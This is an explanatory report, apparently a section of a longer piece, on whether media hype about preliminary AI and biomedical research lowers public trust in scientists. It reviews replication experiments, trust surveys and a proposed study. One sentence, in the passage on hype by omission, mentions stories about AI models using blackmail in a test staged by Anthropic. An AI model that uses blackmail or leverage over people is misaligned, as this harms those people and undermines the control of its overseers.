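Newspapers published 223 articles about the ten papers, about 22 each, but only 57 about 67 later studies on the same questions, less than one each. Only one of those 57 articles mentioned that an earlier, widely reported finding had weakened.

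Ten papers about one disorder are a small sample. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues (2017) compared each of 4,723 studies linking a risk factor to a disease with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of all the studies on a question. Newspapers had covered 156 of the studies, and the meta-analyses confirmed 76 of those, or 49%.

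| Type of study | Studies that newspapers covered | Covered studies that the meta-analysis confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle risks such as smoking, initial and later studies | 63 of 639 (10%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |
| Other risks such as genes, initial studies | 48 of 366 (13%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Other risks such as genes, later studies | 45 of 3,718 (1%) | 29 of 45 (64%) |

For genes and other risks that people cannot change through lifestyle, newspapers were about eleven times as likely to cover an initial study as a later one, although the initial studies they covered were confirmed only half as often. They never covered an initial study that found no link. Across all topics, 234 articles reported 35 initial findings that meta-analyses did not confirm. Four articles covered a later study that found no link and mentioned that it contradicted the original claim.

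These failures can happen even when the original researchers did not cheat and reporters did not exaggerate. First studies are often small, and a small study usually has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, so the first published estimate tends to be too high. Later studies then find a smaller effect. The reporters could have described each paper accurately and still left readers with a false belief.

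Journal prestige explains part of the imbalance. In the ADHD research, the studies that newspapers covered appeared in journals with an average impact factor of 17.1, compared with 6.4 for related studies they ignored. Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Prestigious journals favor new findings and promote them to reporters, while studies that find no effect often appear in less prominent journals.

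Corrections in AI research may also get little coverage, but for a different reason. The rerun of Apple's puzzles and the comment on the essay study both appeared on arXiv, as the originals had, so a difference in prestige was not the obstacle. But so many new preprints appear that a correction is easily missed, and a university has little reason to issue a press release about a flaw in somebody else's work. The figures for AI may not match those for ADHD or genetics, since some claims about AI, such as a false mathematical announcement, are refuted within a day, while reporters are still interested.

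The medical studies also looked at findings that weakened as evidence accumulated, not at papers that a university had disowned. The Toner-Rodgers case drew a second round of coverage because it involved suspected fraud and a famous institution, which most failed findings do not. Readers who never hear that a finding failed cannot lose trust in science over it, though they may go on believing something false.

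## Experiments on whether hype lowers trust in science

Many scholars argue that hype eventually makes people trust science less, but no experiment has tested the whole argument. In the most direct test, hype in videos about AI had little immediate effect on how credible viewers considered scientists. People do lose some trust when they read about retractions or failed replications, but the experiments that show this did not raise participants' hopes first, and they concerned psychology or science in general, not AI.

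### The erosion argument

The argument has five steps:

1. News coverage leads readers to expect too much from a result.
2. The result turns out to be wrong, or less useful than the coverage promised.
3. Readers notice.
4. They blame the scientists, and not only the reporter, the press office or the company.
5. They come to trust scientists in general less, including those who exaggerated nothing.

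If any step fails, hype does not lower trust in this way. It could still lower trust more directly if readers dislike scientists who boast.

In *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (2013), which dealt mainly with biotechnology, the bioethicists Zubin Master and David Resnik examined the argument that hype lowers trust in science. They thought the argument was intuitive but found no evidence that hype had lowered trust, and they called for research on the question. They also distinguished trust from enthusiasm. Someone who has waited years for a self-driving car may lose interest in the technology and still think its engineers are competent and honest.

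Later papers differ in how confidently they claim that hype lowers trust. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2020) writes that hype "might" inflate expectations and so undermine trust. Intemann cites Master and Resnik for a different point, that scientists may need to generate enthusiasm to pay for their research. Sobkowicz (2026), in the September preprint *Below the Surface*, states as fact that "hype spends down public trust" and leaves a disappointment that "attaches to science as a whole", citing only Master and Resnik, who had found no evidence for this.

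### Whether hopes rise and readers notice the letdown

There is some experimental evidence that overselling a study misleads readers. Summaries written to attract clicks did so in Serra-Garcia's experiment on health and climate research. Vicsek and colleagues found that AI coverage in three leading US newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures, so it may not have raised readers' hopes very far. People who follow AI through company announcements or social media may expect much more.

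Disappointment is common in medicine, where many widely reported findings later fail. AI is a harder case for the erosion argument, because some predictions that looked inflated, such as the one about truly conversational chatbots, came true. A reader whose high hopes come true has no reason to feel let down, even if the original story went well beyond the evidence.

Newspapers also rarely report that a finding has failed, so most people who read the original medical stories would not have known there was anything to be disappointed about.

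People can test some AI claims themselves, unlike claims about a gene. Someone who has read that chatbots outperform lawyers may ask a chatbot a legal question and get an invented court case. AI research could therefore disappoint people even without follow-up coverage. But that person may well blame the company that sells the chatbot, without connecting the mistake to a preprint they saw in the news a year earlier.

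### Ten videos about AI

*The hype effect* randomly assigned 622 people in the United States to watch one of ten videos about AI. The videos were about either self-driving cars or finance, and they varied in hype (neutral, low or high), outcome (good or bad) and source (neutral, an international broadcaster or a scientific institution). Afterwards, the viewers reported their emotions and rated the credibility of scientists, journalists and news sources.

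The amount of hype and the kind of outcome had "limited direct effects" on how credible viewers found the scientists. Ratings of journalists and sources depended more on viewers' attitudes to AI, their emotions and who produced the video. More anxious viewers gave lower ratings to scientists, journalists and sources.

The researchers conclude that anxiety helps explain how coverage affects credibility, but they did not randomly assign people to feel anxious. People who already distrusted AI may have felt more anxious and given lower ratings whichever video they saw. The link is still worth investigating because fear of AI's consequences may matter more than broken promises. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that, in a national survey, worry about unintended consequences largely explained why Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than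 other scientists.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of hype. With about 62 people per video, a comparison of two videos would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about d = 0.5 (a medium-sized effect) or larger. Grouping the videos to compare one half of the sample with the other would lower that threshold to about 0.22. Ten videos are also too few to cover every combination of topic, hype, outcome and source, which makes it harder to tell whether hype or something else about a video changed the ratings.

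The main problem is timing, which a larger sample would not have solved. Viewers gave their ratings right after seeing one video, before any promise could fail. Someone who has just heard that self-driving cars will soon end traffic accidents has no reason yet to feel let down, and might even think more highly of scientists. Under the erosion argument, trust falls only later. The result is evidence against the simpler idea that hype puts people off scientists immediately, but we can learn little from it about what happens after a disappointment.

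### Stories about science going wrong

Other experiments test the effect of the disappointment that can follow hype. For *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science* (2021), Ophir and Jamieson randomly assigned 4,497 US adults in early 2019 to read different kinds of stories adapted from real news.

| Kind of story | Example |
|---|---|
| A discovery | A new way to treat leukemia with immunotherapy |
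| Dishonest research | Retracted claims about eating behavior |
| Science in crisis | An "alarming increase in the number of retractions" |
| Scientists tackling a problem | Psychologists trying to make their studies more reliable |
| Control | Baseball |

Stories about problems in science lowered trust in scientists and made people's beliefs about them more negative. Stories that described science as broken or in crisis had more extensive effects than those about dishonest research or about scientists tackling a problem. The researchers called the effects "adverse, if small", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where they did the work. None of the stories changed support for funding science.

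This experiment is the best evidence that blame can spread from particular failures to scientists in general. If its five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 900 people, enough to detect a difference as small as d = 0.13. But the people who read about retractions had not first read excited coverage of the same studies, so the experiment shows that bad news about science lowers trust but does not show whether earlier hype makes the loss larger.

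When MIT disowned Aidan Toner-Rodgers's preprint, a reporter could have told the story of one student's apparent fraud or presented the case as proof that AI research is broken. Ophir and Jamieson's results suggest that the second framing would damage trust more widely. A warning that AI research is full of hype also portrays science as being in crisis, so it could lower trust even among people who had never noticed any hype.

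Readers' existing attitudes seemed to matter too. Among participants who thought the stories about a crisis, or about scientists tackling one, were typical of science, those with high trust in science were more likely to believe that science corrects its mistakes, while those with low trust were less likely to. The same report of a failed AI result might reassure one reader and confirm another's suspicions. But the researchers did not randomly assign trust or the view that a story was typical, so this pattern may have other explanations.

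Journalists could mention corrections more often. In 2018, Jamieson found that only 29% of a sample of articles that described science as being in crisis said that science corrects itself. Scientists wrote 34% of the articles, so they were also responsible for some of the framing.

### What failed replications do to trust

In the 2010s, psychologists discovered that many published findings could not be reproduced when other researchers repeated the studies. Researchers in the Reproducibility Project, the best-known attempt, repeated 100 psychology studies. About 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one. Psychologists then began testing how news of this "replication crisis" affects the public.

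According to Wingen's doctoral thesis, *Trust in Science*, Anvari and Lakens (2018) found in an experiment with 1,129 people that learning about the replication crisis lowered trust in past psychological research and did not raise trust in future research. *Public Trust in Psychology in Light of the Replication Crisis* (Wingen, Berkessel and Englich, 2019) reported five experiments with 1,451 people. In one, participants guessed how many of the Reproducibility Project's 100 studies had replicated. The average guess was 61, and people who guessed lower also trusted psychologists less.

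That correlation could not show which came first, so the researchers then gave people different replication figures. Some read that 39 of the 100 studies had replicated, others 61, and others 83. *The replication crisis lowers the public's trust in psychology* (Warren, 2019) reports that those given the lowest figure trusted psychologists significantly less than those given the highest.

According to a review by Mede and colleagues, Hendriks and colleagues (2020) found that a failed replication also lowered people's trust in the individual scientists behind the original study. Participants rated the study as less credible and the researchers lower on expertise, honesty and goodwill. This supports the step in which people blame scientists, because participants doubted the researchers' character even though a study can fail to replicate through bad luck.

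### Whether trust recovers

Several of these experiments also tested whether explanations or reforms restore trust. Wingen and colleagues told some people that psychologists had become more open about their methods and data. In another experiment, they attributed failed replications either to questionable practices, such as publishing only surprising results, or to small differences between the original studies and the replications. In a third, they told people, falsely, that 83% of recent studies had replicated in a new project. None of these messages clearly raised trust.

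A later German experiment used videos instead of short texts. One group watched a roughly seven-minute video on the replication crisis and its causes. The other watched the same material plus three and a half minutes on how psychology had reformed.

| Information added to the bad news | People per group | Trust, compared with people who did not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms (Anvari and Lakens) | About 280 | Similar for past research, lower for future research |
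| More openness (Wingen and colleagues) | About 95 | No clear difference |
| Reasons for the failures (Wingen and colleagues) | About 95 | No clear difference |
| Recent studies replicate far more often (Wingen and colleagues) | About 95 | No clear difference |
| A video about reforms (German experiment) | About 195 | Slightly higher for researchers and for current findings, lower for past findings |

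In the German experiment, trust in researchers was 5.2 out of 7 with the extra information and 5.0 without it (d = 0.26). An experiment with groups of 95 would fail to detect an effect of that size more than half the time, so Wingen's results do not show that explanations are useless. But the video experiment does not show that trust fully recovered, because it had no group that gave ratings without hearing about the crisis. The reform video was also longer and more upbeat, which may have affected the ratings.

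The drop in Anvari and Lakens's experiment is more surprising, because people lost trust in future research after hearing how psychologists planned to improve it. Altenmüller, Nuding and colleagues (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, relay three possible explanations. People may have been shocked that the reforms were not already normal practice, or may have thought the reforms too weak. The third explanation is that the text about reforms began with the failures, whereas the texts for other groups began with the history of psychology.

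Self-criticism seems to earn more trust for individual scientists than for whole fields. Altenmüller and colleagues found that the public considered researchers more trustworthy when the researchers criticized their own work and said they intended to improve. An AI researcher who publicly corrects an exaggerated press release might therefore gain trust, although nobody seems to have tested this.

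### How small losses could add up

A single overstated story probably costs scientists very little trust, because most readers drop out somewhere along the five steps. With invented but plausible numbers, suppose that 30% of the public reads a story, half of those readers believe it, a tenth of the believers hear that the result failed, and half of those blame the scientists. If the people who blame them lower their trust by half a point on a five-point scale, the average loss across the public is:

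0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00375 points

No survey could detect the loss of trust from one such story, about 0.004 points. If every loss were permanent, a hundred such stories would lower average trust by about 0.4 points, a serious decline. If people instead regained a tenth of the lost trust between stories, the total loss would never exceed about 0.04 points, however many stories appeared.

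How quickly people regain trust matters more to its long-run level than the exact size of each loss. The experiments cannot measure this recovery, since they mostly test trust minutes after people read a text. They also show everyone the news of a failure, while in ordinary life the chance of hearing it may be one in ten or less. They therefore probably overstate the average effect of one failure on the public, while missing any effect that builds up over years.

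Sobkowicz compares science to metal that slowly weakens under a steady load and then suddenly breaks. If the comparison holds, high average trust would not prove that science is safe. Sobkowicz does not claim to know whether science is near such a breaking point, and acknowledges that no early-warning indicators exist yet. The comparison is a reason to collect data over many years, but without that data it is not evidence that trust is wearing away.

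### When enthusiasm becomes hype

An experiment on hype also depends on what counts as hype. Intemann points out that science communication has several goals that can conflict, including accuracy, helping people predict what will happen, generating enthusiasm and building trust. Scientists could not tell patients or investors what to expect without going beyond the existing evidence, so some exaggeration in this sense is unavoidable.

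Intemann argues that enthusiasm becomes hype when it exaggerates the benefits of research, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions that the evidence does not support. Whether a claim is hype depends partly on the audience. Experts who read a grant application can judge its promises, so an optimistic application may do no harm, while the same claims could mislead newspaper readers. It also depends on how much harm a false claim could do, so a claim about a medical treatment needs stronger evidence than one about a harmless gadget.

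Intemann's main example is a 2016 Washington Post story headlined "Stanford researchers 'stunned' by stem cell experiment that helped stroke patient walk". The trial tested the treatment's safety in only 18 patients and had no comparison group, so it could not show that stem cells had caused anyone to walk. Six patients had serious medical problems after the treatment. The article explained that the trial was small and tested only safety, and the lead scientist warned against overselling it. Intemann still considers the coverage hype because of the overall impression it gave.

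A story can also hype research by leaving things out. Many articles have described athletes getting injections of platelet-rich plasma, which is made from the patient's own blood. Most did not claim that the injections had been shown to work for sports injuries, but they also did not mention how little evidence there was. An experiment that varied only how excited the language was would miss this kind of hype, including calm AI stories that omit context, such as those that reported how often models used blackmail without explaining that Anthropic had staged the test.

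Intemann calls exaggerated risks "alarmism" and prefers to distinguish it from hype because its aim is to make people cautious or afraid. *The hype effect* used one scale of hype for both good and bad outcomes. If optimistic coverage makes viewers hopeful and pessimistic coverage makes them anxious, the two could affect trust in opposite ways, so reporting their effects separately would be more informative than reporting a single average.

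Hype can also do harm without lowering trust, because people may believe the claims and act on them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several world leaders promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine based on small studies. Some COVID-19 patients then refused to join trials of other treatments, and people who needed the drug for lupus or arthritis faced shortages.

### Whether less trust is always a loss

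People who lose trust after a scientific failure may have trusted too much before. Participants in a study by Wingen and colleagues guessed that 61 of 100 psychology studies had replicated, when about a third to a half had, depending on the measure. People who read that 39 had replicated trusted psychologists less than those who read the false figure of 83, but they were also much better informed.

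The same reasoning applies to medical news. Suppose a reader assumes that nine out of ten newly reported risk factors for disease are real, but later research confirms only about half. Learning this would give the reader good reason to trust the next headline less, which would probably lead to better decisions.

Wingen argues in the thesis that blind trust in science is undesirable, since some findings deserve more confidence than others. The German video experiment provides some evidence that people can make this distinction. Compared with the other group, people who heard about psychology's reforms trusted past findings less (3.7 versus 4.4 out of 7) but current findings a little more. Asking only about psychology in general might have shown almost no change.

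In *Lying Increases Trust in Science* (2025), the philosopher Byron Hyde argues that scientists' openness raises trust only when they have good news to disclose and lowers it when the news is bad. An institution that cared only about being trusted might therefore do best by hiding its failures or lying about them. Hyde does not recommend this and thinks it is better to teach people that science is fallible, so that ordinary failures do not shock them.

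The replication experiments mostly fit Hyde's account. Milder disclosures may lower trust less, since labeling a COVID-19 study as a preprint hardly changed trust in the scientists. Hyde's remedy is plausible but hard to put into practice, because telling people that science is fallible may itself lower their trust at first, as seems to have happened with Anvari and Lakens's participants.

Losing trust in science can do harm when trust falls below what the evidence justifies, or when one failed study lowers trust in unrelated research. In two studies by Wingen and colleagues early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with 962 participants, people who trusted science more were also more willing to accept and follow protective measures such as social distancing. These were correlations, but if trust does influence behavior, a person who stops believing doctors because an AI study failed would be worse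 off. The experiments on hype and replication mostly measure how much people trust scientists, and that measure cannot distinguish a justified drop in trust from an overreaction.

### The missing experiment

A proper test of the erosion argument would raise people's expectations, tell them the results had not held up, and then measure whom they blame. Researchers could recruit a panel and send each member one story about AI research a week for six weeks. Half the panel would get overstated versions, and the other half accurate versions of the same stories. A few weeks later, half of each group would read that most of the results had not held up, while the rest would read about something else.

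The table shows what the average trust in scientists might be at the end, on a five-point scale. The numbers are invented.

| Stories people read first | Later read that the results failed | Read no follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Accurate | 3.6 | 3.7 |

In this example, news of a failure lowers trust by 0.3 points among people who read the overstated stories. It also lowers trust by 0.1 points among those who read accurate ones, because failures are unwelcome even without hype. The effect of hype is the difference, 0.2 points. If both groups had lost the same amount, the failures would have hurt trust but hype would not have added to the loss. Existing experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities because they either stop before the failure or begin with it.

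The researchers would need about 3,100 people, almost 800 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference, assuming individual ratings typically vary by about one point. They would need fewer if they measured everyone's trust at the start, but they would have to recruit extra people to replace those who dropped out. A panel of this size is feasible, since Ophir and Jamieson recruited a larger one.

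The researchers should measure trust separately for the scientists in the stories, AI researchers, scientists in general, journalists and companies. This would show how widely readers spread the blame and whether they blame the people who exaggerated. The researchers should also ask readers to judge new results, half of them well supported and half weak. If disappointed readers became more skeptical only of the weak results, the experience would have made them better judges. If they dismissed both kinds equally, hype would have damaged their trust in work that deserved it.

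Real AI results that later failed would make the best material for these experiments, because researchers would not have to invent failures. They would still have to mislead some participants with overstated stories. After at least a month, they should measure trust again to see how much of any lost trust returns on its own, and then tell everyone the truth.

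## What surveys show about trust in scientists and AI researchers

Americans' trust in scientists fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic but has been roughly level since November 2022, when ChatGPT launched and AI became a staple of the news. This timing does not fit the argument that AI hype is eroding trust in science. Trust has fallen in some other countries during the AI boom, but the surveys do not show why. Americans do rate AI scientists lower than other scientists, but hype is only one of several possible reasons.

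### The American trend

Since 2016 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, has asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". They can answer a great deal, a fair amount, not too much or none at all. In the most recent survey, in October 2025, 28% chose a great deal and 49% a fair amount, according to Pew's *Trust in Science Survey* (2026). The total of 77% was ten points lower than in April 2020 but about the same as the 76% in 2016.

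Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, counting people who lean toward each party, had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The Republican figure fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has been fairly steady since. Republicans and people who lean Republican make up about 46% of the public, so this drop could account for the whole national decline in that period, which ended almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

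Pew asks the same question about other groups. The table adds together the two favorable answers.

| Group | April 2020 | September 2022 | Autumn 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 87% | 77% | 73% | 77% |
| The military | 83% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| School principals | 83% | 68% | 66% | 70% |
| Journalists | 48% | 44% | 42% | 47% |
| Business leaders | 48% | 39% | 35% | 36% |
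| Elected officials | 36% | 28% | 25% | 28% |

Confidence in scientists dropped by four points in the first survey wave after ChatGPT's launch. Confidence in every other group in the table also dropped, by two to four points, and AI hype is unlikely to explain the drop for groups such as the military. By 2025, after three years of heavy AI coverage, confidence in scientists had risen by four points, back to its earlier level.

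The results of another Pew question fit the erosion argument a little better. The share of Americans who said science has had a mostly positive effect on society fell from 65% in November 2021 to 57% in autumn 2023, then recovered to 61% in 2025. The share who called the effect mostly negative stayed at 7% or 8%, so most of those who changed their minds moved to the middle answer, that the good and bad effects are equal. Pew did not ask which part of science respondents had in mind, and in those years it could easily have been vaccines.

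The General Social Survey, which has run since the 1970s, shows a similar pattern. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, more than 80% of Americans have consistently had at least some confidence in the scientific community. The share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022, as trust in other civic institutions was also falling.

These surveys could still miss a small effect. Pew asks only half its sample about scientists, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. A slow loss of trust caused by hype could also cancel out a recovery in trust after the pandemic. The newest wave predates the 2026 AI results in mathematics and the coverage of them.

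### Trust in other countries

The broadest single measurement of trust comes from Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. They surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 and combined the answers to 12 questions into a score from 1 (very low trust) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country's average counted as low, though Russia and several other former Soviet republics scored relatively poorly.

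Respondents rated scientists higher on competence (4.02) than on integrity (3.58), good intentions (3.55) or openness to other views (3.33). About 57% said that most scientists are honest, 11% said that most are dishonest, and the rest chose the middle of the scale.

A single survey cannot show a trend, but this one would make a good baseline if repeated, because its fieldwork began in the month ChatGPT appeared. The integrity score would be the most useful one to compare, since readers who feel misled by hype have more reason to doubt scientists' honesty than their skill. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because Cologna and colleagues could not establish that people answering in different languages used the scale in the same way.

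The Wellcome Global Monitor shows a decline in trust in science. The newest edition, from the British charitable foundation Wellcome (2026), draws on surveys of more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. Salisbury, in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, reports that 72% had "some" or "a lot" of trust in science, down from 80% in 2020 and 77% in 2018. The share with little or no trust rose from 13% to 19%. The fieldwork took place in 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), so the decline since 2020 spans both the later part of the pandemic and the AI boom.

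The United States is an exception to the global decline. About 52% of Americans said they trust science a lot, compared with 26% of people worldwide. The share of Americans who think science benefits most people in their country rose from 48% in 2018 to 57%. If AI hype were a major cause of the decline, the United States would be an unlikely exception, since it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is only suggestive, because nobody seems to have measured how much AI hype people in each country see.

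Income may matter more. Across the 140 countries, 39% of people who felt comfortable on their income trusted science a lot, compared with 20% of those finding it difficult to get by. Salisbury takes this to mean that trust depends more on people's experience than on the information they receive.

One UK survey result is more closely related to press coverage. *Battle for Reality* (Highfield, 2026) cites the Public Attitudes to Science survey, in which the share of people who thought the science information they hear is "generally true" fell from 50% in 2019 to 40% in 2025. Yet 82% said that scientists make a valuable contribution to society. People may have become warier of what they hear about science without turning against scientists. However, the question covered all of science, and false claims about COVID-19 are at least as likely to have caused the fall as exaggerated stories about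 AI.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Surveys that ask about scientists in general could miss a loss of trust in AI researchers, who are a small part of the profession. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, by Walter, Ophir and colleagues, compares AI researchers directly with other scientists. The team surveyed a national panel of US adults about climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about both AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716).

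Each set of questions had 13 items, which the researchers group into five factors:

- Credibility is whether scientists are competent and trustworthy.
- Prudence includes whether their work avoids unintended consequences.
- Unbiasedness is whether they can keep their own biases out of their conclusions.
- Self-correction is whether science catches mistakes, takes responsibility for them and prevents fraud.
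- Benefit is whether the work helps the country and the person answering.

The table gives average scores, from 1 to 5, for nine of the 13 items. Higher scores are always more favorable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the science causes them.

| Item | AI, 2024 | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
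| Trustworthy | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Overcome bias | 2.72 | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Fraud prevented | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Benefit the country | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Benefit me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

AI science averaged about 2.97 across all 13 items in 2025, compared with 3.30 for science in general. Climate science had averaged 3.26 in 2023. The differences between AI science and the other two were statistically significant, but the difference between climate science and science in general was not.

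Americans seem to have broader doubts about AI scientists than the abstract of Walter and colleagues' paper suggests. Walter and colleagues attribute AI's low ratings to the belief that it has unintended consequences. That item got AI's lowest score in both 2024 and 2025, and in 2024 it also showed the largest gap between AI and science in general, at 0.67 points. By 2025 the gap had narrowed to 0.52, smaller than the gaps for trustworthiness (0.59) and personal benefit (0.54), and it made up only about an eighth of the total difference across the 13 items.

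The low score for trustworthiness would fit a belief that AI scientists had oversold their work, but distrust of technology companies could also explain it, and none of the 13 items measures perceived exaggeration. The self-correction scores offer less support for the erosion argument. People thought AI science was nearly as good at catching mistakes and preventing fraud as science in general, which would be surprising if a series of failed results had disillusioned them.

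The average rating of AI science rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, from 2.90 to 2.97, though the change was not statistically significant. Two surveys a year apart are a weak test of an effect that might build up over decades, and the researchers had no ratings from before ChatGPT.

### Political ideology and media use

Liberals rated AI, science in general and climate science higher than conservatives did, but the difference was smallest for AI. It was 0.28 points for AI and 0.85 for science in general in 2025, and 1.32 for climate science in 2023. Ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in people's ratings of AI, 17% for science in general and 31% for climate science.

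Walter and colleagues had asked the panel in March 2023 which media they used, such as centrist news outlets, Fox News, social media and alternative health sites. Media use and ideology together accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings of climate science and 38% for science in general in 2025, but only 7% for AI, so where people get their news predicts little about what they think of AI scientists.

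The links between media use and ratings of AI science run against the argument that press coverage erodes trust. In 2025, people who used more centrist news or more social media rated AI science slightly higher, by 0.09 and 0.07 points respectively for each step on the scale of media use. No other type of media had a statistically significant link with AI ratings that year.

This is weak evidence about hype, because the researchers asked about types of media, not AI stories. Two people who follow the same newspaper may read very different amounts about AI, and one may see only stories about risks. The researchers also recorded media use in a single month, one to two years before the ratings.

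### Cause, effect or neither

A survey might find that people who read more AI news trust AI scientists less. That link could arise in three ways:

| Media use is | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cause | AI news → trust in AI scientists | Readers see promises fail and trust the scientists less |
| An effect | Trust in AI scientists → AI news | People who already distrust AI scientists look for stories about their failures |
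| Neither | AI news ← fear for one's job → trust in AI scientists | Worried workers follow the news closely and also resent the researchers |

All three explanations would produce the same correlation. Asking about media use first, as Walter and colleagues did, makes the second less likely but doesn't exclude it, since people may have formed their opinions before either survey. Adjusting for ideology helps with the third but doesn't account for people's fear of losing their jobs. Walter and colleagues say future studies should examine whether the link between media use and opinion is causal.

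The causes could also cancel each other out. If AI news lowered trust but people who like AI read more of it, a survey might find no link between reading AI news and trust. The small positive links in 2025 therefore don't prove that AI news is harmless.

### What else changed in the same years

Political change can move trust quickly. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked Americans whether they had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who did rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. A presidential election took place between the two surveys. Swings this large would make an effect of AI hype on trust in government scientists almost impossible to detect.

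The link between political orientation and trust in scientists varies by country. Cologna and colleagues found no clear link in most countries, and in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more. They suggest that what political leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology.

In the summer of 2026, 39% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 69% expected harm to privacy and 58% expected harm to jobs. Medical research was the main exception. That spring, 57% had said AI would help it and 16% had said AI would harm it.

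These fears differ from disappointment, because a person who thinks AI will take millions of jobs believes that it works. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which does not suggest widespread disappointment. Fear of AI could explain the low ratings of AI scientists even if every news story had been accurate. But as Walter and colleagues point out, coverage that dwells on AI's dangers may feed that fear.

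Opinions of AI and of AI scientists don't always match. Liberals rated AI scientists a little higher than conservatives did, but Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm jobs (66% to 50%). Polls that ask only about AI therefore don't reliably measure trust in the people who study it. One such poll is the NBC News survey reported by Fortune (2026), in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

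Distrust of companies is another possible explanation. King's College London surveyed 4,262 UK adults about their trust in scientists. According to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), 63% gave scientists at least seven out of ten for trust, but only 34% had high trust in scientists who work for private companies. Much of the best-known AI research comes from companies, so when a pollster asks about "AI scientists", many people may think of OpenAI or Google before a university.

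News coverage may strengthen that association. CARMA, a media-monitoring firm, reports that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in AI coverage but were among the sources people trusted least on the subject. Academics were the most trusted. If hype reduces trust, it could do so mainly for the executives who promote the results, with little effect on trust in the researchers who produced them.

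### Whether people think AI news is exaggerated

No survey published in 2026 appears to have asked people whether they think AI research is oversold, and by whom. Asking this would be a simple way to test part of the argument that press coverage of preliminary AI research erodes trust in science.

The closest survey evidence on whom the public blames for exaggerated research coverage is a US survey from February 2026 about who spreads misinformation in general. The American Press Institute found that 66% of teenagers and adults said politicians bear a great deal or quite a bit of responsibility. About 55% said the same of social media companies, 54% of social media users, 43% of influencers and 35% of local news, with national news and AI companies in between. This suggests that the public does not mainly blame newsrooms. But the word "misinformation" makes people think of fabricated or partisan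 claims, and they might answer differently about a real study with an exaggerated headline.

Polls about AI and the news can look more relevant than they are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 51% of Americans expect AI to make online news and information less accurate, but that is a judgment of how AI will affect the news, not of how well the news covers AI. In a poll by Talker Research, a commercial pollster, 54% of Americans said they were getting tired of hearing about AI, which people can feel even when the stories are accurate.

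Pollsters could fill the gap by adding two questions to an existing survey. The first would ask whether news stories overstate, understate or accurately describe how impressive AI research is. The second would ask those who see exaggeration whether they mainly blame scientists, universities, companies or journalists. Repeating the questions every year alongside ratings of AI scientists would show whether the answers and the ratings change together.
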